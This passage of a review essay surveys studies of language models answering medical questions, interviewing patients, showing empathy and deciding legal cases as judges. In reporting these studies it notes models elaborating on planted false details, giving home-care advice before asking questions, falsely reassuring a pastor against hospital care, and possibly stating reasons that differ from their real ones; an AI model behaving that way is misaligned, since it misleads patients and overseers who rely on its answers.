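A bilingual test of models released between February and July 2026 gave results at the other extreme from the dental audit. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six models 36 questions that patients ask about a disease in which bone in the hip joint dies. They asked each question in English and in Chinese, with web search switched on. The models produced eight hallucinations in 432 answers. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol had four, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro had one each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Another 24 answers had safety-related omissions, all minor.

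These are very good results, but 72 answers are too few to show that a model never hallucinates. A model that hallucinated in 4% of such answers would have about a 5% chance of giving 72 answers with no hallucinations.

| Study | Task | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaf and Ozcan | Dental questions, 45% with something invented | Any unsupported element | 89.8% |
| Allaf and Ozcan | The same answers | An error that could change treatment | 13.0% |
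| Von der Stück and colleagues | Diagnosis from one image | An invented finding, or the wrong scan type or body part | 74.4% |
| Omar and colleagues | Written cases with a planted false detail | Elaborating on the detail | 50–82% |
| Wu and colleagues | Doctors' questions to specialists | A potentially severe error, usually an omission | 2.9–24.6% |
| Cao and colleagues | Patients' questions about one disease | A claim that guidelines contradict or don't support | 1.9% |

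The task may explain the results in the table better than progress in the models does, even though Cao and colleagues tested the newest ones. In a 2024 study that Adiniaev and colleagues review, ChatGPT-3.5 answered 60 questions from people caring for relatives with dementia, and the raters found no fabricated answers. That model was weaker than GPT-4o, which elaborated on more than half of the planted details. A model is less likely to invent facts when it answers ordinary questions about a well-documented disease.

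Rates also depend on the definition, as the two dental rates show, and on the prompt. Changing the prompt more than halved GPT-4o's errors. In the radiology test, rates on the same images ranged from 51.7% to 82.8% across models. Even within radiology, results depend heavily on the task. Von der Stück and colleagues cite a board examination with many images on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0% and the average human candidate 72.9%.

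These rates don't directly measure harm. A hypothetical system that gives 1,000 answers might include a faulty citation in 900 of them and dangerous advice in five. Another might make errors in only 20 of its 1,000 answers, all of them dangerous. The second system has a far lower hallucination rate but could hurt four times as many patients. Actual harm also depends on how many of the errors people act on. Hallucination rates usually exclude omissions too. The ChatGPT-3.5 answers to caregivers, for example, were 93% accurate but scored only 63% for comprehensiveness.

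### What reduces the errors

The method researchers have studied most is retrieval, where a system searches guidelines, journals or a patient's records and bases its answer on what it finds. Basu and Huynh reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025 and reported that retrieval cut hallucinations by 30% to 50%. These are relative reductions, so applying them to the 66% average in the planted-detail experiment would still leave a rate of 33% to 46%. The range is a rough guide because the studies defined hallucination in different ways and Basu and Huynh rated only 11 of them as high quality.

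Retrieval can compensate for a model's smaller size. In a urology study that Heydari and Alavi describe, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and retrieval gave better answers than a version with 70 billion and no retrieval. The system with retrieval also identified "Aadhises" as a fabricated disease and declined to answer. In NOHARM, the four tools that search the literature had the lowest rates of severe error. Retrieval works less well for rare diseases because there is less to find, and an accurate document can still reinforce a patient's mistaken idea.

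Declining to answer is the right response to a made-up disease, but models differ greatly in how often their answers express uncertainty. On the dental questions with invented elements, Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some uncertainty in 42.2% of its answers and Llama 3.3 in 8.9%. Eight answers expressed uncertainty but described the invented protocol anyway. A model that declines whenever a name is unfamiliar will also fail some patients whose disease is rare but real. Similarly, the double check that Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5 prevented many wrong answers but also some right ones.

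Having a model check its own work reduced hallucinations by 20% to 35% in the studies that Basu and Huynh reviewed. Wu and colleagues found that teams in which one company's model reviewed another's scored 2.6 percentage points higher than models that reviewed their own answers, on a combined measure of completeness and correctness. Models from different companies probably make somewhat different mistakes. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

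Human review had the largest reported effect, reducing errors by 85% to 95%, though busy clinicians may not catch this many in practice. Combinations of methods, such as retrieval followed by verification, generally worked better than any single method.

### Missing experience or missing facts

Such errors may occur because the model lacks a fact, or has it but is poorly calibrated, meaning that it answers with more confidence than its knowledge justifies. This explanation is simpler than the argument from experience, which is that the model makes these errors because it has never been ill or afraid.

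For invented sources, the simpler explanation is clearly right. Knowing whether a journal article exists doesn't require experience of illness. The success of retrieval also supports this explanation, because a search gives a model documents but no experience. With web search, the models that Cao and colleagues tested made very few false statements about hip pain, even though they had never felt it.

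In the planted-detail experiment, a cautionary prompt cut GPT-4o's error rate from 53% to 23% without adding any information about medicine or about being a patient. Many of the errors therefore came from poor calibration rather than missing facts or missing experience. The model went along with the question by default, even when it was able to avoid the error. In NOHARM, instructions asking for complete recommendations similarly improved the general-purpose models' scores, so these models had been omitting recommendations they were able to make. The specialised medical tools did worse with the same instructions, perhaps because their makers had already tuned them for the task.

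Missing facts and poor calibration may not explain all medical hallucinations. Heydari and Alavi report that a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues attributed more than 64% of them to faulty reasoning and the rest to gaps in knowledge. The people who classified the errors agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain. If it is roughly right, many models had the relevant facts but failed to connect them. This is a weakness in grasping causes, which is different from lacking lived experience. Kim and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step reduced it.

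Other findings fit either explanation. One is the weakness that Rao and colleagues found at the start of a case, when, as Mass General Brigham points out, there is little information. A shortage of facts would produce that weakness, but so would a lack of clinical experience, since a good doctor's experience should help her most when she has little else to go on.

The argument from experience is most plausible for omissions. The models often left out counselling and follow-up, among other things, and a doctor who has been a frightened patient may remember to explain what to do if the rash comes back at night. But doctors leave things out too. The 101 generalists who worked on the NOHARM cases scored lower than the leading models, even when they had an AI assistant. Their experience of illness and of patients did not make their written plans more complete than the models', though it might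 have helped them more with a patient in the room.

NOHARM gives some support to the more modest version of the argument, that people can't foresee where a machine will go wrong. The researchers rewrote each case in ten ways that should not have changed the advice, for example by adding an irrelevant past illness, and every model did worse. Part of the decline may be due to chance, because the researchers tracked each model's worst score across the versions, and the worst of several scores tends to be lower than a single score.

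The dental audit suggests that some failures are predictable. The five models, each from a different company, tended to make their serious errors on the same questions. On a scale from 0 (the question makes no difference) to 1 (the question accounts for all the variation), the clustering was 0.83, although the scoring rules produced some of it. Anyone who knew which questions contained an invention could have guessed where most of the dangerous answers would be. Allaf and Ozcan knew because they had written the inventions, but a dentist who has misremembered the name of a protocol has no reason to think her question is risky.

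## Diagnosis and empathy with real patients

When a dentist or family doctor asks an AI model a question, they have already decided which facts to mention. Patients often don't know which facts matter, and some withhold the one that frightens them most. A written case leaves out the work of getting those facts from the patient, because its author has already selected them.

In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine* (2026), Natasha Chida, who directs a training programme for doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital, describes a woman she saw as a medical student. The woman had abdominal pain and constipation, and Chida concluded that it was irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the woman the same questions, then noticed that she was looking at the floor. He gently told her that she seemed worried and asked what she was thinking. The woman's sister had just been diagnosed with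 advanced colon cancer, and the woman feared that she had it too.

The diagnosis didn't change, because the supervisor still thought irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely cause. But he and the patient spent the next 15 minutes discussing her fears, her future cancer screening and his reasons for not suspecting cancer now. Chida argues that great doctors "define the input", while AI reasons from whatever input it gets.

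Her story only partly supports this. The supervisor had known the patient for a long time, and a routine question about illness in the family might have revealed the sister's cancer without anyone reading the patient's face. Chida also concedes that AI could probably replace doctors who only have time to ask questions and announce a plan.

Diagnosis depends heavily on conversation. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), doctors reached their final diagnosis for 66 patients after just reading the referral letter and taking a history. Medical notes don't fully preserve such conversations. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, studies have consistently found differences between what patients report and what doctors write down,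 partly because doctors are short of time and take notes selectively.

### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what happens when a member of the public has to give the model the facts. Their randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

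Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that when researchers gave medical scenarios directly to the models, they named the right condition 94.9% of the time and a suitable next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose a correct action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

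The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that slight changes in a question could produce very different answers. Replies also mixed good and bad advice, and participants struggled to tell them apart.

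The participants weren't ill, which limits the result. They had only a scenario to draw on, whereas someone who is really out of breath can describe how it feels in answer to a model's questions. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy studies should recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms at home as they occur. The models in the Oxford study are also old. Even when given every fact, they chose the right action only a little more than half the time, and a better conversation would not have fixed those errors.

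### Answering before asking

Newer models still tend to give advice too early. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that open with a vague message. In one, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes, has skipped insulin and is breathing strangely, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

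In 9 of 12 conversations, the models suggested home care before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of them began by asking about long-term illness or regular medication, and one recommended toast and bananas. They did better when the opening message was "chest hurt". All three started with emergency warnings and questions. The risk therefore seems greatest when a serious illness sounds harmless.

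A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the cases of premature advice from nine to none. But only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. Hua and colleagues ran each case only once per model and condition, so their figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes this to training, which doesn't teach models to notice what is missing. That explains the effect of the instruction better than a lack of human experience does, since the models could ask good questions when told to. Two of them still missed the diabetes question, but knowing to ask it is also standard medical knowledge.

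Patients may also play down their symptoms, as the man with chest pain did. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation in which, for more than half of emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. When family or friends minimised the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The test format may explain some of these failures. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five newer models judged urgency correctly 63.6% of the time when they had to answer in a fixed format and 70.1% with natural wording.

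### Does a proper interview help?

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that asking questions helps. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Google randomly assigned 13,917 users of its Fitbit app to one of five chatbots, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used the standard questions that medical students learn, and two chose their own.

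The versions of SymptomAI that interviewed users were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead the conversation. The versions that asked standard questions listed the right diagnosis among their top five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, though this difference could be due to chance. SymptomAI's lists were right more often than the lists doctors made after reading the same conversations.

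The participants were real people describing their own symptoms, but Breda and colleagues could score only the 1,228 who later reported a diagnosis from a health professional. In *SymptomAI*, a shorter account for Google's research blog, Breda and Sunshine (2026) also acknowledge that the doctors couldn't ask their own questions. The comparison therefore tests how well the AI and the doctors reason from a finished interview, but not how well they conduct one.

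*MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested how well doctors in training and language models interview simulated patients. On 60 difficult cases, the doctors reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time and the models 27%, and the doctors needed 40% fewer turns. In one example, a patient described heart failure vaguely, and the model asked generic questions that led it away from the diagnosis. This is evidence that doctors can still be better at deciding what to ask, at least when cases are hard and patients are unhelpful.

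SymptomAI does not fully answer the Oxford study either. Its score depends on whether the right diagnosis appeared on the chatbot's list, whereas the Oxford study measured what people concluded and decided to do. A SymptomAI user could get a list of five conditions that includes the right one and still pick a wrong one.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google has gone further with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which it designed for medical conversations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) had 100 patients chat with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *The Lancet* published the study in October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

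AMIE keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses these to choose its next question. Before giving its assessment, it summarises the patient's account and invites the patient to correct the summary. A doctor watched every conversation by screen sharing, ready to stop it if there was a risk of harm.

No doctor had to stop any of AMIE's chats with patients. According to the preprint, supervisors commented three times, once to correct AMIE, which had mistaken a past operation for a future one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to up to six chats.

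Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and first in 56%. Doctors who compared AMIE's lists with those of the patients' own doctors, without being told which was which, found them similar in quality.

These are good results for a chatbot that could not examine anyone, but they probably overstate its ability somewhat. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these. Many of the doctors had seen AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list may have influenced the diagnosis that the researchers later used to score AMIE. The clinic had screened out emergencies, and the study left out mental health complaints, known pregnancies and patients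 whose main language wasn't English. The study had no comparison group of patients who prepared in another way.

Chida's patient, the woman with abdominal pain, would have been a good test of whether AMIE asks about family history. Reviewers thought it had taken an inadequate family history in four cases, and in 43 others they found it acceptable that it had taken none. Leaving it out may be reasonable for a sprained ankle, but if AMIE hadn't asked this woman about her family, she might have gone home without mentioning her sister.

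In a randomised trial in China, 2,069 patients either used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist or went straight in. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that consultations lasted 3.1 minutes when patients used PreA on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes without it, and that patients found communication easier. Even 4.4 minutes gives a doctor little time to notice a patient's body language. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* points out that specialists in the control group received a report containing only the patient's age and sex. A nurse with a questionnaire might have produced some of the same benefit. The trial mainly measured time, coordination and communication, so it doesn't establish that patients got better diagnoses.

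### Seeing and hearing the patient

A newer version of AMIE works by video, so it can use information from a patient's face and voice that text leaves out. One part of the system handles the conversation, another plans the questions, and a third detects signs such as a cough. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared AMIE with ten primary care doctors on 100 scenarios played by professional actors. AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, and the doctors did so in 77%. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 98% of cases for AMIE and 90% for the doctors, a difference that could be due to chance.

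AMIE also scored higher than the doctors on observing and examining patients (74% to 47%), largely because it asked patients to perform movements on camera, while the doctors tended to rely on questions. It still made mistakes a doctor in the room would probably catch. For example, it missed that a patient with a problem in the right knee was moving the left one.

So newer systems, at least those designed to interview people, have closed much of the part of the Oxford gap that comes from poor questioning. It is still unclear whether people then make better decisions about their health. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* mentions an ongoing nationwide randomised study with the healthcare company Included Health.

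### Choosing between two treatments

In the Boston clinic, the patients' own doctors made more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE did. A plan can be medically sound and still be wrong for the patient. *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Weinstein, 2026), written with the physician Ogan Gurel, describes a retired teacher with an abnormal heart rhythm. An AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive procedure, and she arrived frightened and convinced that it was the only correct choice. She cared most about avoiding a long recovery and staying well enough to visit her grandchildren. Medication suited her better, and the evidence supported it too.

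Suppose, with invented figures, that the procedure ends the symptoms of 70 patients in 100 and causes a serious complication in four. Tablets end the symptoms of 50 in 100 and cause a serious complication in one. Only the procedure requires several weeks of recovery. If the end of symptoms is worth 100 points to a patient, she can say how many points a complication or the recovery would cost her:

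| Patient | Cost of a complication | Cost of recovery | Procedure | Tablets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder who can't work with the symptoms | 200 | 5 | **57** | 48 |
| Teacher who wants to travel | 400 | 15 | 39 | **46** |
| Builder who dreads a complication | 600 | 5 | 41 | **44** |

For the first builder, the procedure scores (0.70 × 100) − (0.04 × 200) − 5 = 57, and tablets score (0.50 × 100) − (0.01 × 200) = 48. The second builder minds the recovery no more than the first but is less willing to risk a complication, and that difference alone reverses the choice. The medical facts are the same for all three patients, so even a system with perfect data on them could not determine from those facts alone which treatment was best for each patient.

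A model can ask a patient "What matters most to you?", although Weinstein and Gurel think AI is unable to address the question. Interpreting the answer is harder, and *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* expresses doubt that a system without human experience could do it. People rarely have a number ready for how much they dread a complication. A patient who says she doesn't want "any fuss" might mean that she fears the operation, or that she doesn't want to trouble her daughter for a lift.

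A model could check its interpretation by confirming it with her, much as AMIE does with symptoms. It could also describe a bad recovery week by week and ask whether she would still choose the procedure. Doctors need such checks too, since their own experience may lead them to assume that patients want what they themselves would want. Researchers could test both models and doctors by comparing their recommendations with the choices patients make after careful counselling, or by asking patients months later whether they regret their choice.

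The Boston study didn't test this. AMIE could mention options for the patient to raise with a doctor, but the researchers kept its full treatment plans from patients and doctors. More than a fifth of patients said they couldn't rate how well it involved them in treatment decisions. It therefore remains unproven whether AI can elicit a patient's goals.

### Comfort, inference and shared feeling

People use "empathy" for at least three different things:

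- Comforting words, such as "That must be frightening."
- Correct inference, such as working out that a patient is afraid and what she is afraid of.
- Shared feeling, such as being a little afraid with her.

A person can say comforting things, understand what someone feels, or share that feeling without doing the other two. A receptionist may say soothing things by habit, and a skilled fraudster may work out exactly what people fear without sharing their fear.

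Chatbots have done best at writing comforting replies. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers and colleagues compared doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions from a public Reddit forum. Health professionals who did not know who had written each reply preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of evaluations. They rated 45% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. But the doctors were answering strangers in their spare time, their replies were about a quarter as long as ChatGPT's, and the patients who had asked the questions did not rate the replies.

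*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft et al., 2025) pooled 13 later, similar comparisons and found that chatbots had an advantage in empathy equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. The ratings were mostly of written text, which doesn't convey a doctor's voice or facial expressions.

The advantage is less clear with voice and video. Doctors who evaluated recordings of AMIE's video consultations rated its empathy at 82% and the human doctors' at 71%. The actors who played the patients saw no significant difference. They rated the human doctors higher on building rapport, but this could be chance. The study required the human doctors to keep their cameras off.

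People also respond differently when they believe a machine is involved. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis and colleagues showed people identical medical answers with different labels. Participants found the answers less empathetic and less reliable if the label named an AI, even one working with a doctor. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that people say they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's, though few studies have checked what they actually do.

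The Boston patients knew they were talking to an AI, and many of those interviewed still called it empathetic. They were less sure that it was honest or would keep their information confidential. These patients had volunteered and knew they would soon see a doctor, so they may have viewed the AI more favourably than other patients would.

False reassurance can harm patients. According to the lawsuit that Yarza Navarro-Schär describes, the people around the Florida pastor urged him to go to hospital while ChatGPT reassured him. Some of the doctors who supervised AMIE worried about the opposite error, that it might be too supportive of a patient's anxiety about a minor complaint.

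Models have done much worse at inferring what someone feels. In automated tests using audio and video clips, AMIE scored 88% on recognising behaviour that indicates pain but 29% on judging a patient's emotional state. Nagda and colleagues also cite research on voice systems that could identify distress when asked but often ignored it when making important decisions. Such a system might correctly describe Chida's patient as worried and still not ask her why.

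### Which of these affects diagnosis?

Correctly inferring what a patient feels seems to be the part of empathy most likely to improve diagnosis, because noticing fear can prompt a question that brings out a missing fact. The evidence is indirect. Breda and colleagues showed that fuller interviews lead to more accurate diagnoses, but they did not test whether reading a patient's emotions adds anything to good questions. AMIE's 91% in the video study suggests that most of those cases didn't depend on reading emotions. But the patients in that study were actors following scripts, and a real patient who is ashamed may not answer even a well-chosen question.

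AMIE diagnosed more cases correctly than doctors whom the actors found about as empathetic, so comforting words don't explain its accuracy. Comfort might still help by making people more willing to talk. In Boston, two patients told AMIE about concerns that weren't on their charts, one about pregnancy and the other about mental health. The study excluded both patients because it did not cover those subjects. They may have found it easier to tell a chatbot, or nobody may have asked them properly when they booked. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary a chatbot's warmth while keeping its questions the same.

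No one has tested whether shared feeling improves diagnosis. If AMIE feels nothing, its results show that a system can diagnose many ordinary complaints without shared feeling, which counts against the strong claim that reliable judgement requires human experience. Shared feeling may still help doctors, though. Chida's supervisor told her, "When you care, you get a feel for it", and doctors who feel something for a patient plausibly look more closely.

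An experiment could test this with the man who insists that his chest pain is nothing. Actors would play him by video to doctors and to an AI, sometimes hesitating before the answer and sometimes not. If the hesitation led doctors to ask another question and reach the right diagnosis more often, but did not change what the AI did, that would be good evidence that the doctors had an advantage in inference. To attribute that advantage to shared feeling, researchers would also have to find that the doctors who felt most for him were the ones who noticed the hesitation.

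## Language models tested as judges and jurors

Noticing that a patient is afraid may give a doctor a fact she needs for the diagnosis, but feeling sorry for a defendant usually doesn't help a judge determine whether he broke the law. Formalists hold that judges should set such feelings aside and decide by the legal rules alone. Realists hold that judges also respond to fairness, policy and sympathy, and many of them think the law is better for it.

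This disagreement makes an AI judge harder to assess than an AI doctor. If a judge and a model reach different decisions on the same case papers, which decision is right may depend on one's view of a judge's role.

### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had already decided in experiments by Spamann and Klöhn. The appeal was based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer of the Yugoslav army, who had supported a Serb force that attacked Muslim civilians in the 1990s war. The legal question was whether he was guilty if he knowingly helped such a force, or only if he "specifically directed" his help towards its crimes. The real appeal court required specific direction and overturned his conviction.

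Spamann and Klöhn gave participants one of two earlier rulings as a precedent to guide them, both real decisions of the same tribunal. One ruling held that specific direction is unnecessary, which favours upholding the conviction, and the other held that it is required, which favours reversal.

They also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat deeply regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The difference was meant to be legally irrelevant because the statute's requirements don't depend on a defendant's conduct after the war.

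GPT-4o received the facts, the statute and both sides' arguments in full. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words, too long for the model to process, so GPT-4o used its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The rates below are calculated from the differences and effects they report.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges upholding conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
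|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

When precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o always upheld the conviction, 60 percentage points more often than the judges did. In the other three versions of the case, its rate was within 16 points of theirs. Overall, precedent influenced GPT-4o but sympathy had no clear effect, and the reverse was true of the judges. Posner and Saran conclude that the model and the students were formalists and the judges were realists.

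The evidence about the judges is weak, though, because only about eight of them on average saw each version, and nearly all of the sympathy effect comes from the first row of the table. The judges were also twice as likely to uphold Horvat's conviction when precedent favored him as when it was against him. Neither formalism nor realism predicts that, and the small sample may explain it.

GPT-4o was not a very strict formalist either. It upheld 76% of convictions even when precedent favoured reversal, compared with about 60% for the students. It may have learned from its training text that most real appeals fail. Its decisions also varied between runs. When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 came out differently.

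No explanation from the judges, the students or GPT-4o included sympathy as a reason for the decision. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. GPT-4o never gave reasons that supported the opposite of its recorded decision. Three judges did, but they had only an hour to read the file and decide.

### Telling the model to weigh sympathy

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should do the same. The model began to mention Horvat's work for reconciliation in its explanations but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt, and sympathy still had no effect on its decisions. The instruction did remove the effect of precedent, which brought the model's decisions slightly closer to the judges', but only because it was following the law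 less.

The researchers also had GPT-4o read Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate one of their companions. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when told to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it followed precedent and upheld the conviction every time. When asked to be a legal realist, it explained why the precedent was good policy.

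GPT-4o showed a sympathy effect under only one instruction, which told it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. According to the paper, the model then agreed more often with the sympathetic defendant's conviction, the reverse of what the judges had done.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times, using newer models and GPT-4o at other settings, with mixed results. In 12 of these tests, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The two exceptions were both GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro was among the 12, though its rates still differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by about 60.

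Eight of the repetitions used models that could read every document in full. Four showed a sympathy effect, one of them in the wrong direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries had left out the subtle cues about the defendant. But by their own description, those cues were in the facts and the arguments, which GPT-4o received word for word. A few models did treat the sympathetic defendant more leniently, so a system can reproduce this human tendency without having felt sorry for anyone, presumably because it learned the pattern from text.

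### A car accident and a cap on damages

Because few American judges ever hear a war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used an ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. A court has valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law gives her the full amount, while Kansas law, as it then stood, capped such awards at $250,000. The judge must decide only which state's law applies.

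Which state's law applies depends on where the plaintiff sues. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard, applying the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took this to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

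In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer the experimenters counted as correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither showed a statistically significant sympathy effect.

The judges' score understates how well they follow clear law. Averaged over the four versions set in each state, they followed Wyoming's rule 77% of the time and South Dakota's standard 45%. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer. One factor in the standard is where the injury happened, and one judge who chose Kansas law pointed out that the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. If that was a permissible reading, GPT-5 leads partly because it read the standard as the experimenters did. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

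Some of the judges seem to have avoided the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the experimenters' reading of the law called for it in 46%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard, which suggests that the looser standard gave judges room to do what they thought was fair. Many other judges also dislike caps. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment.

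The finding that sympathy didn't sway these judges is uncertain. In three of the four pairs of versions that differed only in who was sympathetic, the judges favoured the sympathetic party more often. In one Wyoming pair where the law required the cap, every judge applied it when the driver was sympathetic, but only a third did when the injured woman was. With 61 judges spread over eight versions, the pattern could be chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

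Other models scored anywhere from 50% to 100%:

| Model | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule. It apparently applied the law of the state where the two people lived, whatever the local law required.

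On questions with no settled answer, the choice of model can matter even more. For Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. This was advice to a party, not a court ruling, but a court that adopted one of these models might also adopt its approach to contracts, perhaps without realising it.

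### Is sympathy an error?

Eric Posner, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, thinks the models' formalism may be a weakness. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students apply the law in the same rigid way and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" *Judge AI* argues that if the model is better than the judges because it follows precedent, then the students must be better too, which seems absurd.

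The argument is weaker than it looks, because students would make poor judges for many reasons, such as never having run a trial, and could still be right about this appeal. To show that the judges departed from precedent out of skill, one would need evidence that their results were better. Oddly, Horvat did worse with the judges when precedent was on his side, which doesn't suggest skill.

A better argument for realism is that legislators can't foresee every case. When a rule would produce an absurd or cruel result, a judge who bends it can spare the people involved and maintain public confidence in the courts. Formalists reply that people need to know the law in advance, and that voters can remove legislators who write bad rules but usually can't remove a federal judge who won't follow the law.

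The two experiments seem to call for different answers. Horvat's regret might be a good reason for a shorter sentence, but it can't change what the statute required when he helped the army. Posner and Saran mention that remorse could conceivably suggest he lacked a guilty mind, but none of the judges said so. If the judges decided his appeal out of sympathy, they probably erred, and GPT-4o was right to disregard sympathy.

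The cap is a harder case. Posner and Saran distinguish sympathy for a person from the moral view that anyone who has been wronged, even someone unpleasant, deserves full compensation. They also note that the materials on South Dakota's standard allow a court to consider which state has the better law. A judge who asked whether the cap was fair to a disfigured woman may therefore have been doing part of her job. GPT-5's answer was also defensible, but a judge that always settles such questions the same way may never consider whether a case deserves an exception.

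If sympathy is a proper reason, judges should say when they rely on it so that the other side can reply and an appeal court can review it, but none of these judges did. Posner calls the gap between judges' stated and real reasons the "paradox of the official story", and suggests that models trained on published opinions learn only the official part. For someone who worries about hidden favouritism, this may be an advantage. But models' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones, which is one of Posner's main objections to AI judges.

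### How far better advocacy sways an AI judge

A judge should change her mind when she hears a good argument, but a party shouldn't win just because its lawyer writes well. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much the advocate affects AI judges' decisions, using 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

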